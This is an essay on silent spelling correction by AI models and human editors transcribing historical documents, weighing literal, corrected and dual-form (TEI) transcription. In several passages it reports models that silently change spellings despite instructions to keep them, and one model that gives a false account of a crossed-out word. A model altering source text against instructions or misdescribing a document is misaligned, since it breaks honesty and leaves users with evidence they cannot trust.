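# Silent spelling correction and normalization by AI models that transcribe documents

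## What silent correction is, and the levels of transcription

Silent correction means changing a document's spelling or wording during transcription without marking the change. Human editors have long done this, often under rules that they print at the front of the edition. AI models that transcribe page images now do it too, but without stating any rules. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model shown the typo "prbolem" will often return "problem". Models also modernize old spelling, replace dialect and expand abbreviations. Someone who only wants to read an old letter may welcome these changes, but a historian of spelling, or a lawyer who needs the exact words of a record, loses evidence and cannot tell from the transcript that it is missing.

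Take an invented line from a letter of about 1760, in a northern English hand:

> my brohter recd nowt at the publick ſale

The writer accidentally swapped two letters in "brother". "Publick" was an ordinary spelling at the time, and Samuel Johnson used it in his 1755 dictionary. "Nowt" is northern English for "nothing", and "recd" is short for "received". The last word begins with a long s, an older form of the letter used at the start and in the middle of words. A transcriber can render this line in at least four ways.

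| Level | The line | What the transcriber still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly diplomatic | my brohter recd nowt at the publick ſale | Which marks are letters, which letters are capitals, how closely to imitate shapes and layout |
| Semi-diplomatic | my \*brother rec[eive]d nowt at the publick sale | Which letter forms to merge, how much punctuation to add, whether to mark expansions and corrections |
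| Normalized | My brother received nought at the publick sale. | Which standard of spelling to follow |
| Modernized | My brother received nought at the public sale. | Where spelling ends and wording begins |

### The levels

The philologist M. J. Driscoll, in *Levels of transcription*, defines a transcription's level by how much of the information in the original it includes. He uses W. W. Greg's distinction between "substantives", the actual words of a text, and "accidentals", surface features such as spelling, punctuation and word division. A strictly diplomatic transcription keeps every feature that print can reasonably reproduce, down to variant letter forms and line breaks. It leaves abbreviations unexpanded and, at its strictest, slips of the pen uncorrected. A fully modernized transcription keeps the substantives and updates everything else, sometimes so thoroughly that Driscoll doubts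 whether it still counts as a transcription. Between the two he places levels such as "semi-diplomatic" and "semi-normalized", but he doesn't fix their boundaries because practice varies too much. He prefers to examine how the transcriber treated each feature. Each of the two middle rows of the table therefore shows one of many possible versions.

Even the strictest level leaves room for judgement. *Transcriptional implicature* (Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux, 2026) analyses an edition of William Penn's papers whose editors conceded that nobody can always tell a capital "c", "k" or "s" from a small one in seventeenth-century handwriting. A transcriber must also choose whether to imitate a medieval punctuation mark or, as Driscoll notes, replace it with the nearest modern one.

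Semi-diplomatic transcription involves more editorial decisions, so two transcriptions with that label can give different letters for the same text. Driscoll expects the transcriber to correct obvious slips in all but the most diplomatic work. One convention is to mark the corrected word with an asterisk and give the original in a note, which is why "brother" has an asterisk in the table. Supplied letters commonly go in brackets or italics, though some editors expand abbreviations without any mark when they see no doubt about the reading. *TRIDIS* (2025), a corpus of medieval and early modern manuscripts for training text recognition, describes most of its parts as semi-diplomatic. In those parts, the editors silently expanded every abbreviation, merged letter variants and used mostly modern punctuation. Ex scriptore's *Transcription Guidelines* (2018), written for a collection of medieval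 texts at Oxford, uses the same label for transcriptions that respect the manuscript's readings "on the whole" and add punctuation, paragraphs and capitals.

Normalizing requires a standard. The third row of the table follows the dictionaries of the writer's own day, so "publick" stays but "nowt" becomes its standard relative "nought". Some scholars use the word more narrowly. *Diplomatic or Semi-diplomatic Transcriptions* (Mihram, 2017) uses "normalized" for an edition that keeps the original wording but puts it into modern orthography, which is the table's fourth row. It can be hard to do both. "Nought" is arguably the same word as "nowt" in standard spelling, but the natural choice for a reader today is "nothing", which is a different word, so a transcriber who writes it has altered a substantive.

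A second pair of terms concerns the shapes of letters. Robinson and Solopova (1993), in *Guidelines for Transcription of the Manuscripts of the Wife of Bath's Prologue*, distinguished graphic, graphetic, graphemic and regularized transcription, and chose graphemic for their edition of Chaucer. CATMuS, a project that prepares medieval manuscripts for machine reading, follows their definitions in its *General principles*. A graphetic transcription records every form of each letter, while a graphemic one preserves the sequence of letters and ignores how the scribe drew them. For the invented line, the two differ only in the long s, which gives "ſale" in a graphetic transcription and "sale" in a graphemic one. "Brohter", "recd", "nowt" and "publick" stay as they are in both.

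Merging letter shapes usually loses little information, but occasionally it makes two words impossible to tell apart. OCR-D's *Ground truth level overview*, which sorts reference transcriptions for text recognition into three levels of detail, gives the German example of "Wachſtube", a guardroom, and "Wachstube", a tube of wax. Full normalization goes much further. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) includes a line of Latin in which the scribe wrote "usib" and an abbreviation sign. The graphemic version keeps the sign, but the normalized version has "usibus", so a reader who sees only that version can't tell which letters the scribe left out.

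### What makes a change silent

Readers rarely ask how a transcriber has changed a text because they assume they know. Sperberg-McQueen and his co-authors try to state that assumption in formal logic. They propose that, by default, every piece of the original has exactly one counterpart in the transcript, nothing in the transcript lacks a counterpart in the original, and each matching pair is the same letter or word. An edition then states its exceptions. The Penn editors promised a "completely faithful transcript" and then listed their departures from it: long s becomes short s, "ff" becomes a capital F, and "u" and "v" are swapped to suit modern readers. The editors don't mark these changes where they occur, but anyone who has read the list can expect them and partly undo them.

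A model's transcript normally comes without a list of changes, so the reader assumes by default that it keeps the original spelling, even where the model has changed it.

A model could silently change the invented line in five ways. It can fix a typo ("brohter" to "brother"), modernize an old spelling ("publick" to "public"), regularize a dialect form ("nowt" to "nought" or "nothing"), complete a shortened word ("recd" to "received") and adjust capitals and punctuation (a capital M, a full stop). These kinds of change overlap. "Publick" would be a mistake in a letter written today but was not one in 1760, so telling a typo from an old spelling requires knowing when the writer lived. Completing a word can also mean choosing its spelling. Clérice and colleagues point to Old French pages on which the scribe wrote both "molt" and "moult", so nobody can tell which one the short form "mlt" stands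 for.

Silent correction differs from misreading, where the software mistakes one shape for another and returns, say, "reed" for "recd", and from invention, where it adds text the writer never wrote, such as "late" before "brother". In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, a study of typewritten files from Uruguay's military dictatorship, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) count an "e" read as a "c" on a degraded scan as an ordinary recognition error. They define hallucination as plausible language that the image does not support, or even contradicts. Taken literally, that definition includes "brother" for "brohter", but they list spelling correction as a separate category of failure, alongside incomplete transcriptions, spurious additions and substitutions that alter the meaning. The separation is worth keeping because a corrected spelling still gives the reader the right word, though not as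 the writer spelled it, while an invented word can introduce a false fact.

It can be hard to tell from the output alone which of these has happened. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. They altered words in ordinary web text, rendered the result as clean page images and compared each output with both versions. If the model returned the original word, they counted it as rewritten. If the output was wrong but within two single-letter edits of the altered word, they attributed it to the noise that any recognition software produces. "Brother" is itself only two edits away from "brohter", so they could count it as rewritten only because they knew it was the original word. Nobody has that knowledge about a real letter of 1760, however obvious the guess.

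### How the two kinds of software produce text

Traditional OCR (optical character recognition) engines and vision-language models arrive at their text by different routes. Historical projects still rely largely on the former, among them Tesseract 4, kraken and Calamari, which Kiessling describes in *A Free Lunch?* (2026) as compact recognizers that take one line of writing at a time. Such an engine cuts the image of the line into narrow slices and estimates for each slice which character of a fixed alphabet it shows, or whether it shows none. It then works out which string of characters fits the slices best. In the formulas that Agbeti-Messan, Tranouez and colleagues give in *A Benchmark of State-Space Models vs. Transformers and BiLSTM-based Models* (2026), the estimate for each slice depends on the image alone and never on the characters already chosen. A vision-language model generates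 its text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token depends on the image and on all the tokens before it:

P(text | image) = P(token 1 | image) × P(token 2 | token 1, image) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, image) × …

Suppose such a model has produced "my bro" and the next letters in the image are "hter". In its training text, "my bro" is very often followed by "ther". This expectation, called the model's language prior, helps it recover words where the ink has faded, but it can also outweigh letters that are clear.

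Traditional engines and vision-language models differ in degree. Tesseract and kraken contain layers that process the whole line in both directions, so they can pick up some patterns of the language they were trained on. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested both engines and five vision-language models on Ancient Greek text with scrambled characters. Both engines made more errors than on the ordinary text, but all five models worsened considerably more. The models also failed in ways that the engines did not: they got stuck repeating themselves, produced formatting code or switched to another alphabet. A traditional engine is unlikely to fail in these ways because the line it is reading limits both the length of its output and the characters it can use.

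### Error rates

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER). Both start from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that turn one text into the other, and both divide it by the length N of the correct reference text:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

CER counts character errors and WER counts word errors. Suppose a model returns the modernized row of the table, "My brother received nought at the public sale.", and the reference is the strictly diplomatic line. The capital M accounts for one edit, "brother" for two, "received" for four and "nought" for three. The lost "k", the long s and the added full stop account for one each. That makes 13 edits against a reference of 40 characters, including spaces, so the CER is 32.5%. Six of the eight words differ, counting the full stop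 as part of "sale", so the WER is 75%.

These figures depend heavily on what the scorer ignores. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) leaves punctuation and capitalization out of its normalized error rates. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) converts every long s to a short one before counting errors, on the ground that the variation does not affect meaning. With both adjustments, the same output has 10 edits, a CER of 25% and a WER of 50%. If an editor had already modernized the reference in the same way, both error rates would be zero. An error rate measures agreement with the reference, so it reveals silent correction only if the reference keeps the original spelling.

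Even with a diplomatic reference, a correction and a misreading can produce the same CER and WER. A model that copies the line perfectly except for "brother" makes two edits in one word, which gives a CER of 5% and a WER of 12.5%. An engine that copies everything except "nowt", which it reads as "newl", gets the same scores. On a page of 2,000 characters, one corrected typo of this kind adds a tenth of a percentage point to the CER. In Gardella and colleagues' tests on the Uruguayan files, the best vision-language model had a median CER of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional engine, even though it was among the models that corrected the typists' spelling.

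Editors, and now the people who build and use these models, take three positions on what a transcription should do with spelling. The first is to keep it as written. *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, requires transcribers to copy strictly what the scribe wrote. The second is to give readers corrected text, because a faithful transcription can be as hard to read as the manuscript. The third is to record both the original and the regularized form and let each reader choose which to see.

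## The case for keeping every spelling as written

In 1978 the American bibliographer G. Thomas Tanselle published *The Editing of Historical Documents*, a long essay on how historians were printing the papers of the country's founders. The big editions had begun in 1950 with the first volume of Thomas Jefferson's papers, and their editors aimed for a middle course between literal copying and modernization. Tanselle read their statements of method and found that they mostly kept a writer's spelling but changed much else without marking it. They started sentences with capitals, ended them with full stops, wrote out ampersands and abbreviations, and adjusted punctuation they thought would trouble a reader. The Jefferson edition kept his spelling "recieve" but not his habit of starting sentences with a small letter. Archivists still read the essay, and *Tanselle's Footnote 5* (2017), a blog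 post from FromThePage, a transcription platform for libraries and archives, recommends it to anyone running a transcription project.

In their defence, the editors described these changes at the front of each edition. Tanselle thought this inadequate because readers learned what kinds of change to expect but not where the changes were. The same problem arises with spelling. A rule that regularizes spelling turns several forms into one, so nobody can reverse it. Suppose a letter has the word "public" ten times, sometimes with a final k and sometimes without, and the editor prints every one without it. A reader who knows the rule still faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible originals. Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues ask the more general question of what a reader can infer about an original from the transcript and the rules that connect the two.

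Tanselle also rejected the idea that an editor who tidies a letter is finishing the writer's work. A novelist revises for publication and may well want the printer to fix the commas. But a private letter or diary has no later, polished version for the editor to aim at, so its slips and oddities are part of the document.

Two decades later, Tanselle and David Vander Meulen turned this into a definition, which the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing reproduces in its *transcription* entry. They define transcribing as reporting "precisely what the textual inscription of a manuscript consists of", as far as type allows. This includes letters, punctuation, raised characters, crossed-out words and the lines that connect passages, but not the size of the letters, the gaps between words or the neatness of the hand. They insisted on this because influential guides allowed whole classes of alteration, as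 if "a conscious program of alteration" could count as transcription.

They did not think that this made transcription mechanical. Some characters look like two different letters, and the transcriber has to decide which one the writer wrote. Knowledge of the language can help with that decision, but it is not a reason to change letters that are legible. If the middle of "brohter" in the invented letter of 1760 were a smudge, a transcriber could reasonably read it as "brother", because that is the most likely word. If the h and the t are clear, the transcript should have "brohter".

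By that standard, many of the changes vision-language models make to spelling are not transcription. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* applies the same test to AI conversion of long PDFs. A model that quietly corrects a typo or fixes a misspelled name "is not transcribing; it is editing". The consortium counts such corrections as defects even though it works on accessible reading, and its readers have as much interest as anyone in text that is easy to follow.

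### The argument from evidence

A definition can't show that silent editing does any harm. For that, the people who hold this position need an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Spelling is evidence of when and where someone wrote, how much schooling they had, how they spoke and sometimes who they were.
2. A silent change destroys that evidence.
3. Readers are less likely to notice a plausible change than a garbled word.
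4. A visible error can therefore do less harm than an invisible correction.

Scholars have long used spelling as evidence. Part of the case that Shakespeare wrote three pages of the manuscript play *Sir Thomas More* rests on the odd spelling "scilens", which also appears in the 1600 edition of *Henry IV, Part 2* as the name of Justice Silence. Linguists use spellings such as "sarvant" for "servant" to work out how people pronounced English before sound recording. "Nowt" places the writer of the invented letter in the north of England. A Russian page with letters that the 1918 spelling reform abolished probably predates the reform, or else comes from an émigré press that refused to adopt it.

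Sometimes, though, a spelling is evidence about someone other than the author. Scholars told apart two of the workmen who set the type for Shakespeare's First Folio partly by counting spellings that had looked like noise. One workman preferred "doe" and "goe" and the other "do" and "go", which is little evidence of how Shakespeare spelled either word. A clerk who took dictation would also leave his own spellings in a letter. We can learn almost nothing from some spellings. "Brohter" may show only that the writer was in a hurry. The best reason to keep even these is that the transcriber doesn't know who will use the transcript later or for what.

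Silent correction doesn't destroy the original spelling where the page or a good scan survives, because a reader who suspects a change can go back and check. But a reader has to suspect a change first, and checking is slow. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven million page images of English court records that anyone can open online but only a few dozen scholars can use. The scribes wrote an abbreviated Latin in which about half the words lack one or more letters. A trained reader can need around five minutes for a line, and a page has 20 to 35 lines, so checking one full page could take up to three hours. Nearly everyone else will read only the transcript. Searching also depends on the transcripts, so a historian looking for every "publick" in a million pages will miss any that a model has changed to "public".

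The claim about plausible changes applies most directly to AI. FromThePage tells its users that older recognition systems such as Transkribus and kraken keep the spelling but usually produce gibberish for difficult words, so anyone can see that a machine made the transcript. Many language models, by contrast, silently normalize irregular words.

Software has the same difficulty as human readers. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained TrOCR, a text-recognition model, and Qwen, a general vision-language model, on about 195,000 lines, most of them from eighteenth-century books. The training transcriptions kept the old spelling and the long s. On about 10,000 lines from other books, Qwen made fewer errors, with a CER of 0.60% against TrOCR's 1.05%, but it regularized some of the old spellings. TrOCR kept them more consistently but was more likely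 to let one mistake lead to others later in the line. The researchers checked each wrong word against a list of words from eighteenth-century texts. This kind of check can flag "newl" for "nowt", because no one wrote "newl", but it would miss "public" for "publick", because both spellings were in use.

Some misreadings are also hard to spot, as when an engine turns "recd" into "reed", which is a real English word. The difference is therefore only that misreadings are visible more often than silent corrections, and so far this claim is supported more by expert opinion than by measurements of what readers notice.

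The accuracy figures for the court records suggest how many errors readers would have to notice. Zhang and colleagues trained an engine that reads a line slice by slice and got 79% of words right. Asking Gemini Pro 3 to correct the engine's output raised that to 88%. Out of every hundred words, about 21 are wrong without the correction and 12 with it. If the 12 all look plausible and readers catch none of them, readers would have to catch at least 10 of the 21 for the uncorrected text to leave them with fewer false readings. Specialists in medieval law might catch that many, but a student probably wouldn't.

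The same project also trained TrOCR, which got about as many words right as the slice-by-slice engine but fewer characters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to TrOCR guessing too readily. When the slice-by-slice engine gets a word wrong, it tends to get more of the letters right than TrOCR does, and a Latinist can often work out the rest. In the Helsinki comparison, however, TrOCR was more faithful than Qwen, so how far a system guesses is a matter of degree and depends on the material as well as the software.

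All this supports the claim that a visible error can do less harm than a silent correction, and careful versions of the argument claim no more than that. Gardella and colleagues, for example, write that a silently corrected transcription "may" be less desirable than one with minor recognition errors. But the evidence from the court records concerns wrong words. A plain spelling correction leaves the reader with the right word, so it mainly harms people who study spelling or need to show exactly what a document says.

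Correcting the spelling of a name, unlike correcting most ordinary words, can change a fact. "Smyth" and "Smith" may be two different families, so a model that regularizes a surname can put the wrong person in the record. Readers are even less likely to notice a changed name than a changed word, because both spellings are real names.

### The objection that no transcription is neutral

Some editors reject the ideal of copying what is there as mistaken. Bitner and Dase, writing about a long-running project to transcribe the manuscripts of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, summarize the view Robinson and Solopova set out for it, that a transcriber translates from one system of signs into another, and that translation is interpretation. Elena Pierazzo, a scholar of digital editing, argued in 2011 that a manuscript page has more features than any transcription could record, so every editor selects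 which to keep. In *transcription*, another entry in the same lexicon, Bryant (2002) found that he had to "take leaps" to identify words in a heavily revised manuscript, and even guess at words the writer had started and abandoned.

The objection is clearest for medieval handwriting. In the court records that Zhang and colleagues transcribed, the scribes usually wrote "i", "n" and "m" as one, two and three short upright strokes. Six strokes in a row could be "mm", "nnn", "nim" or several other things, and the strokes alone don't show which is right. A human transcriber therefore needs a language prior as much as a model does, in this case knowledge of which Latin words exist and which would fit the sentence.

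Vander Meulen and Tanselle also select what to transcribe, since they ask for every mark "of textual significance" and somebody has to decide which marks those are. The objection therefore holds against anyone who claims to copy a page without interpreting it. But it doesn't show that changing a legible spelling is the same kind of choice. Robinson and Solopova themselves thought that transcription was interpretive at every level, yet their graphemic transcription kept the scribes' spellings.

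The usual reply to the objection is that an editor can declare the selection, as the editors of William Penn's papers did. An editor can also declare doubt. In the scheme that Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues propose, if nobody can tell whether a letter is an "i" or a "j", the transcriber can record it as "i/j". Bitner and Dase report that the Chaucer project's guidelines changed considerably over twenty-eight years, so a reader also needs to know which version a transcript followed.

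This reply works better for letter shapes than for spelling, because of Tanselle's point about lists. An editor who states that all spelling has been modernized is being honest, but readers still can't recover the original spellings. The reply is even weaker for current AI models, because an editor needs a consistent rule to state. Gardella and colleagues found that a model may correct one misspelling and leave another alone. Someone using such a model can warn readers that it changes some spellings, but can't say which.

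Keeping every spelling as written also lets editors decide what to change. Documentary editors have long preferred a conservative first transcription because changing the source is a job for senior editors, who can do it later with the whole text in view. Pierazzo (2011) distinguishes the transcription, a private working document, from the diplomatic edition, which is published after the editor has proofread, corrected and annotated the transcription. An editor can still produce a readable text from a faithful transcript, but if a model has already corrected the spelling, that decision is made before any editor sees the page.

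### Who applies it to AI transcription

Archivists at FromThePage, accessibility specialists at DAISY, and some people who work with records of political violence and discrimination support keeping every spelling as written. Gardella and colleagues take this position on the files of the Uruguayan dictatorship, which investigators use as evidence of human rights abuses. They also caution, as others tend not to, that software that leaves misspellings uncorrected may still misread the page in other ways.

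Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, describe a chatbot that historians, librarians and computer scientists in South Carolina built on the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher and civil rights organizer. The library already had transcripts of some 19,500 documents from ABBYY FineReader, an older OCR program, but many were poor because much of the material is handwritten. In pilot tests on handwritten historical documents, newer multimodal models produced fluent and broadly accurate text but were less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places. The group kept the old transcripts, on the principle that "a loss of information is preferable to the fabrication of information".

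The choice meant excluding some documents from the chatbot's training, such as a printed page for which the old software had returned only two words. The group's reason for the choice also had more to do with invented names than with spelling. To repair the transcripts they kept, they used a spelling corrector they had built from Wikipedia articles on Southern and civil rights history. A corrector of this kind works from the text alone, so it can change misspellings that McCray or his correspondents actually wrote as well as those the software introduced.

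## The case for corrected, readable text

Most people who open a transcript of an old letter want to know what it says, or whether it mentions their town or their great-grandfather. Irregular spelling makes both harder. In a diplomatic transcript, a search for "received" or "public" won't find the invented letter of 1760, because the writer used "recd" and "publick", and many readers will be puzzled by "nowt". Correcting the text helps these people. It disadvantages only the few who study spelling or need the exact words, and they can usually consult the original.

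Historians made this case long before software could read handwriting. Reingold, who edited the physicist Joseph Henry's papers at the Smithsonian Institution, wrote in *Reflections of an Unrepentant Editor* (1983) that the rare scholar who needs an "absolutely pristine text" should use the manuscript. He thought no printed edition would ever make the originals unnecessary. He also denied that there was one right standard. He kept close to the manuscripts in the Henry edition but lightly modernized a volume of documents for undergraduates, who he thought did not need textual purity. His one firm condition was that editors publicly disclose any practice that routinely changes the text, however slightly.

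### Expanded transcription

*The Conventions of Textual Treatment*, a chapter of Kline and Perdue's *Guide to Documentary Editing*, traces the history of expanded transcription, the method behind the big American editions. The historian Samuel Eliot Morison named it in 1954, when he sorted editorial practice into literal, expanded and modernized. He reserved modernization for translations and for early texts whose spelling might put off an average reader. For most other documents he favoured expanded transcription, which keeps the writer's spelling, capitals and punctuation but starts every sentence with a capital and ends it with a full stop "no matter what the writer does".

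In practice editors changed more than that. Besides altering the punctuation and abbreviations that Tanselle complained about, they moved dates to the top of letters, lowered raised characters to the line and replaced the thorn, an old letter that looks like a y in "ye", with "th". They described the silent changes by type in a general statement. Editors of literary manuscripts often also listed individual changes at the back of the book. The historians generally didn't, but they used brackets or footnotes to mark words they had supplied and deletions that seemed important.

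The Papers of Thomas Jefferson's *Editorial Practice* summarizes the rules of that edition's first volume. The editors kept spelling and grammar, expanded contractions and abbreviations, and silently corrected obvious slips of the pen. Under those rules, with Morison's full stop, the invented line would read:

> My brother received nowt at the publick sale.

Expanded transcription corrects "Brohter" and spells out "recd", but it keeps "nowt" and "publick". It is therefore a precedent for AI models completing shortened words and fixing slips, but not for modernizing old spelling or regularizing dialect.

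The editors of the Jefferson papers, Julian Boyd and Lyman Butterfield, had worked out these rules in the late 1940s. They knew that a modern printed page loses much of an eighteenth-century manuscript, so they printed each letter roughly as a printer of the time would have. They based their style sheet on the products of Benjamin Franklin's press. Printers of the day kept the ampersand only in the names of firms and in "&c", so Boyd and Butterfield did the same. They reasoned that educated men like Jefferson and John Adams would have expected a printer to make such changes. Tanselle's objection that a private letter has no later, polished version applies directly to this reasoning. But Boyd and Butterfield had a second defence, which was that they assumed microfilm of the originals would soon let anyone check what the printed text left out.

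Their first reason depended on who had written the letter. Butterfield changed far less in letters by the women of the Adams family, who had often had no schooling in standard spelling and punctuation, because a printer's conventions would have hidden too much. Editors who borrowed the method overlooked this, and some applied it to people who could barely write. According to Kline and Perdue, this obscured almost all of the texture that Boyd and Butterfield had wanted to preserve. The writer of "nowt" may well be a similar case to the Adams women. Only part of the microfilm appeared. The Library of Congress filmed its own Jefferson papers, but nobody issued a film of the copies that the project had gathered from other collections.

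In *Literary & Historical Editing* (Vogt and Jones, 1981), a collection of conference papers, Vogt reported that most historical editors still objected to a text from which readers could recover every detail of the original, but that many younger ones had begun to question silent changes to punctuation, spelling and abbreviations. He recalled a transcriber who had expanded "Yr. obt. svt.", short for the standard closing "Your obedient servant", as "Your observant servant".

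From volume 30, the editors of the Jefferson edition no longer corrected misspellings silently, and they kept Jefferson's small letters at the start of sentences. In its style guide for the companion series on Jefferson's retirement, Monticello still calls readability and consistency with earlier volumes "prime considerations", and the series' editors silently drop the marks that writers put over abbreviations. But the Jefferson edition is the best-known in this tradition, and its decision to stop correcting spelling silently makes it an awkward precedent for software that does so.

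### Scoring spelling apart from meaning

AI has made the argument from access much stronger, because transcription is now cheap enough to cover a great many documents that realistically would not be transcribed otherwise. In *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, the historian Cohen (2025) recalls spending a month in Cork deciphering the letters of the mathematician George Boole. He now expects tools such as Google's Gemini to make most digitized handwriting searchable and readable. In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) report that their student assistants usually transcribed five to seven pages a day and commercial services charged $6 to $12 a page, while the AI models they tested cost less than a cent a page.

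That is a good argument for machine transcription but not for correction, since a model that kept every old spelling would be just as cheap. Readers may not need much help with spelling, either. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job*, a reply to Cohen by the handwriting-recognition researcher alix-tz, offers the phrase "digtial humaities has finolly beeen sol ved", which is easy to understand even though nearly every word is wrong. Search gains more from correction, because an ordinary keyword search for "humanities" will miss "humaities".

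Humphries and colleagues argued for tolerating corrections through the way they counted errors. They assembled 50 pages in English, written in 33 hands between 1761 and 1827, mostly about the North American fur trade. Three general models and Transkribus, the recognition software that historians use most, each transcribed the set ten times. The researchers prompted the general models to copy the text exactly and keep spelling errors.

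The researchers then scored every transcript twice. The strict score counted any difference from the reference as an error. The modified score ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, as well as the software's corrections of the writer's misspellings, such as "employed" for "employ'd". A wrong digit or a different word still counted as an error. The table gives the average word error rates and the share of strict errors that disappeared under the modified score.

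| System | Strict WER | Modified WER | Share forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus (Titan model) | 19.7% | 13.2% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 14.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 11.0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 15.9% | 8.9% | 44% |

The paper puts the models' accuracy at 84 to 93%, depending on how one treats capitals, punctuation and historical spelling. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, got 84.1% of words right on the strict count and 91.1% on the modified one. Having Gemini revise Claude's transcripts raised the modified figure to 93%. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these, but the question of what to count remains.

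A second score is useful because capitals and punctuation in old handwriting are often ambiguous, so two careful people can disagree about them. A single error rate also gives "employed" for "employ'd" the same weight as a wrong surname or year, although only the latter would mislead someone looking for a fact. Humphries and colleagues add that historians have never shared one standard and have always varied how much they change a text to suit the document and the audience.

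The modified score combines three kinds of difference, so readers can't tell how many of the words excluded from the error count had a changed spelling and how many merely had a doubtful comma. It also excludes the very changes that the prompt had forbidden. Nor is it neutral between kinds of software. Claude made 19% fewer word errors than Transkribus on the strict score and 33% fewer on the modified one. Publishing both scores, as Humphries and colleagues did, solves part of the problem, and a separate count of changed spellings would solve the rest. Humphries has since moved in that direction. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025), he calls most of the newer model's errors "pseudo-errors", but he reserves the term for things such as capitals, punctuation and illegible text, which don't alter how a word is spelled.

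Humphries (2026), in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, recommends automated transcripts for making collections accessible, where they are good enough for most purposes. He treats critical editions as a different kind of work, for which a model can supply only a starting point. This is close to Reingold's view that different uses call for different standards. It also narrows the disagreement, since the strictest defenders of original spelling are mostly concerned with editions and evidence, while Humphries is mostly concerned with the millions of pages that no editor will reach.

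### What documentary editors found

Editors who have tried the newer models on their own documents tend to agree about what is acceptable. In *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), the director of an edition of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore describes giving some of the letters to Gemini 3 Pro. The model got nearly every word right in one by Thurlow Weed, a party boss with dreadful handwriting.

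Gemini did worse on the details that an edition has to preserve. It often got capitals and punctuation wrong, recognized raised letters only occasionally and left out all underlining. It rarely flagged a doubtful word. Where a writer had written one word over another, the edition prints both, but Gemini couldn't recover the first word and had trouble even with the second.

In one letter it also turned "Vetos" into "Votes", which changed the meaning of a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. The mistake shows a problem with forgiving corrected misspellings. "Vetos" is a misspelling of "vetoes", so a scoring program that only checked whether a misspelled word had become a correctly spelled one would count "Votes" as a harmless correction.

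The director concludes that such transcripts will serve historians, genealogists and students well, but that for an edition "'good enough' is not good enough". Other editors disagree about whether AI drafts are worth having. Some projects found even the older models useful for a first draft, while others, including the director's, kept to human transcribers. The director would now let a model produce the first draft if every later check stays in place. The project's staff already go over each manuscript at least four times, with at least two people involved. They too make some changes for ease of reading, which they explain at the front of the edition.

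### Whether a model can follow a policy

An explanation of that kind works only if the changes follow a rule, and models have been inconsistent about which spellings they correct. But human editors were less consistent than their prefaces suggest. The Jefferson edition didn't treat slips of the pen uniformly until volume 24, and Tanselle found several editors breaking their own stated rules. Reingold said he wasn't worried about absolute consistency.

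A mixture of old and new spellings probably does little harm to someone who reads a letter for its contents. It both helps and hinders searching. If a model changes "publick" to "public" in half of a collection, a search for "public" finds more letters than it would in a faithful transcript, but a search for either spelling alone misses some.

One answer is to tell the model which conventions to follow. FromThePage's *How Do You Know Whether AI Is "Good Enough"?* (2025) argues that many differences between Gemini's transcripts and human ones are choices of convention rather than errors, and announces a plan to add each project's own conventions to the prompt. That would at least create a written rule that readers could see, but the model may not follow it. The models in the 2024 study corrected some misspellings despite instructions to keep them, and Gemini followed the Taylor-Fillmore director's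 instruction about line breaks only some of the time.

A model can also mark its own changes. When Cohen gave Gemini a 1799 letter to Alexander Hamilton, the output kept the abbreviation for "your" and put the full word after it in brackets, as a careful editor might. One of its notes on the text explained why the writer had crossed out the word "transmitted", but alix-tz pointed out that the word isn't crossed out in the manuscript. Readers can't rely on a model's account of a document without checking it as well as the transcription.

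Humphries's own answer is to compare the transcripts of three models and have a person check every word where either of the other two differs from the main one. This caught about three-quarters of the wrong words in his test. Of the 33 it missed, about a third were spelling corrections that all three models had made, such as "Moose" for "Mooss". The method is weak against silent correction because it can't flag a change that every model makes.

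The remaining defence is the one Boyd and Butterfield relied on: letting readers see the original. This is more practical now than it was in 1950. A model needs a digital image of a page to transcribe it, and an archive that holds the image can often show it beside the transcript, with a warning that software may have altered the spelling. For a copy meant for reading and searching, this largely meets Reingold's condition that editors avow their changes.

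## The case for recording both the original and the normalized text

The third position is that an archive should keep both the original and the normalized text. A person or a program first transcribes what the writer wrote, and a separate step then produces a normalized version without overwriting the first. A historian of spelling can search the original text, a genealogist can search the normalized one, and either can see where the two differ. An image beside a corrected transcript lets a reader check one doubtful word at a time, but it doesn't help a linguist search a collection for every instance of "publick".

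### Pairing the two forms in one file

Editors already have a standard way to do this. The Text Encoding Initiative, or TEI, publishes guidelines for marking up texts with tags, which are labels in angle brackets that software can process. Three pairs of tags matter for spelling. "Sic" holds an apparent error and "corr" its correction. "Orig" holds an old or irregular form and "reg" the regularized one. "Abbr" holds an abbreviation and "expan" the full word. A further tag, "choice", wraps each pair to show that its members are alternatives for the same place in the text. With these tags, the invented line of 1760 looks like this:

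```
my <choice><sic>brohter</sic><corr>brother</corr></choice>
<choice><abbr>recd</abbr><expan>received</expan></choice>
<choice><orig>nowt</orig><reg>nought</reg></choice> at the
<choice><orig>publick</orig><reg>public</reg></choice>
<choice><orig>ſale</orig><reg>sale</reg></choice>
```

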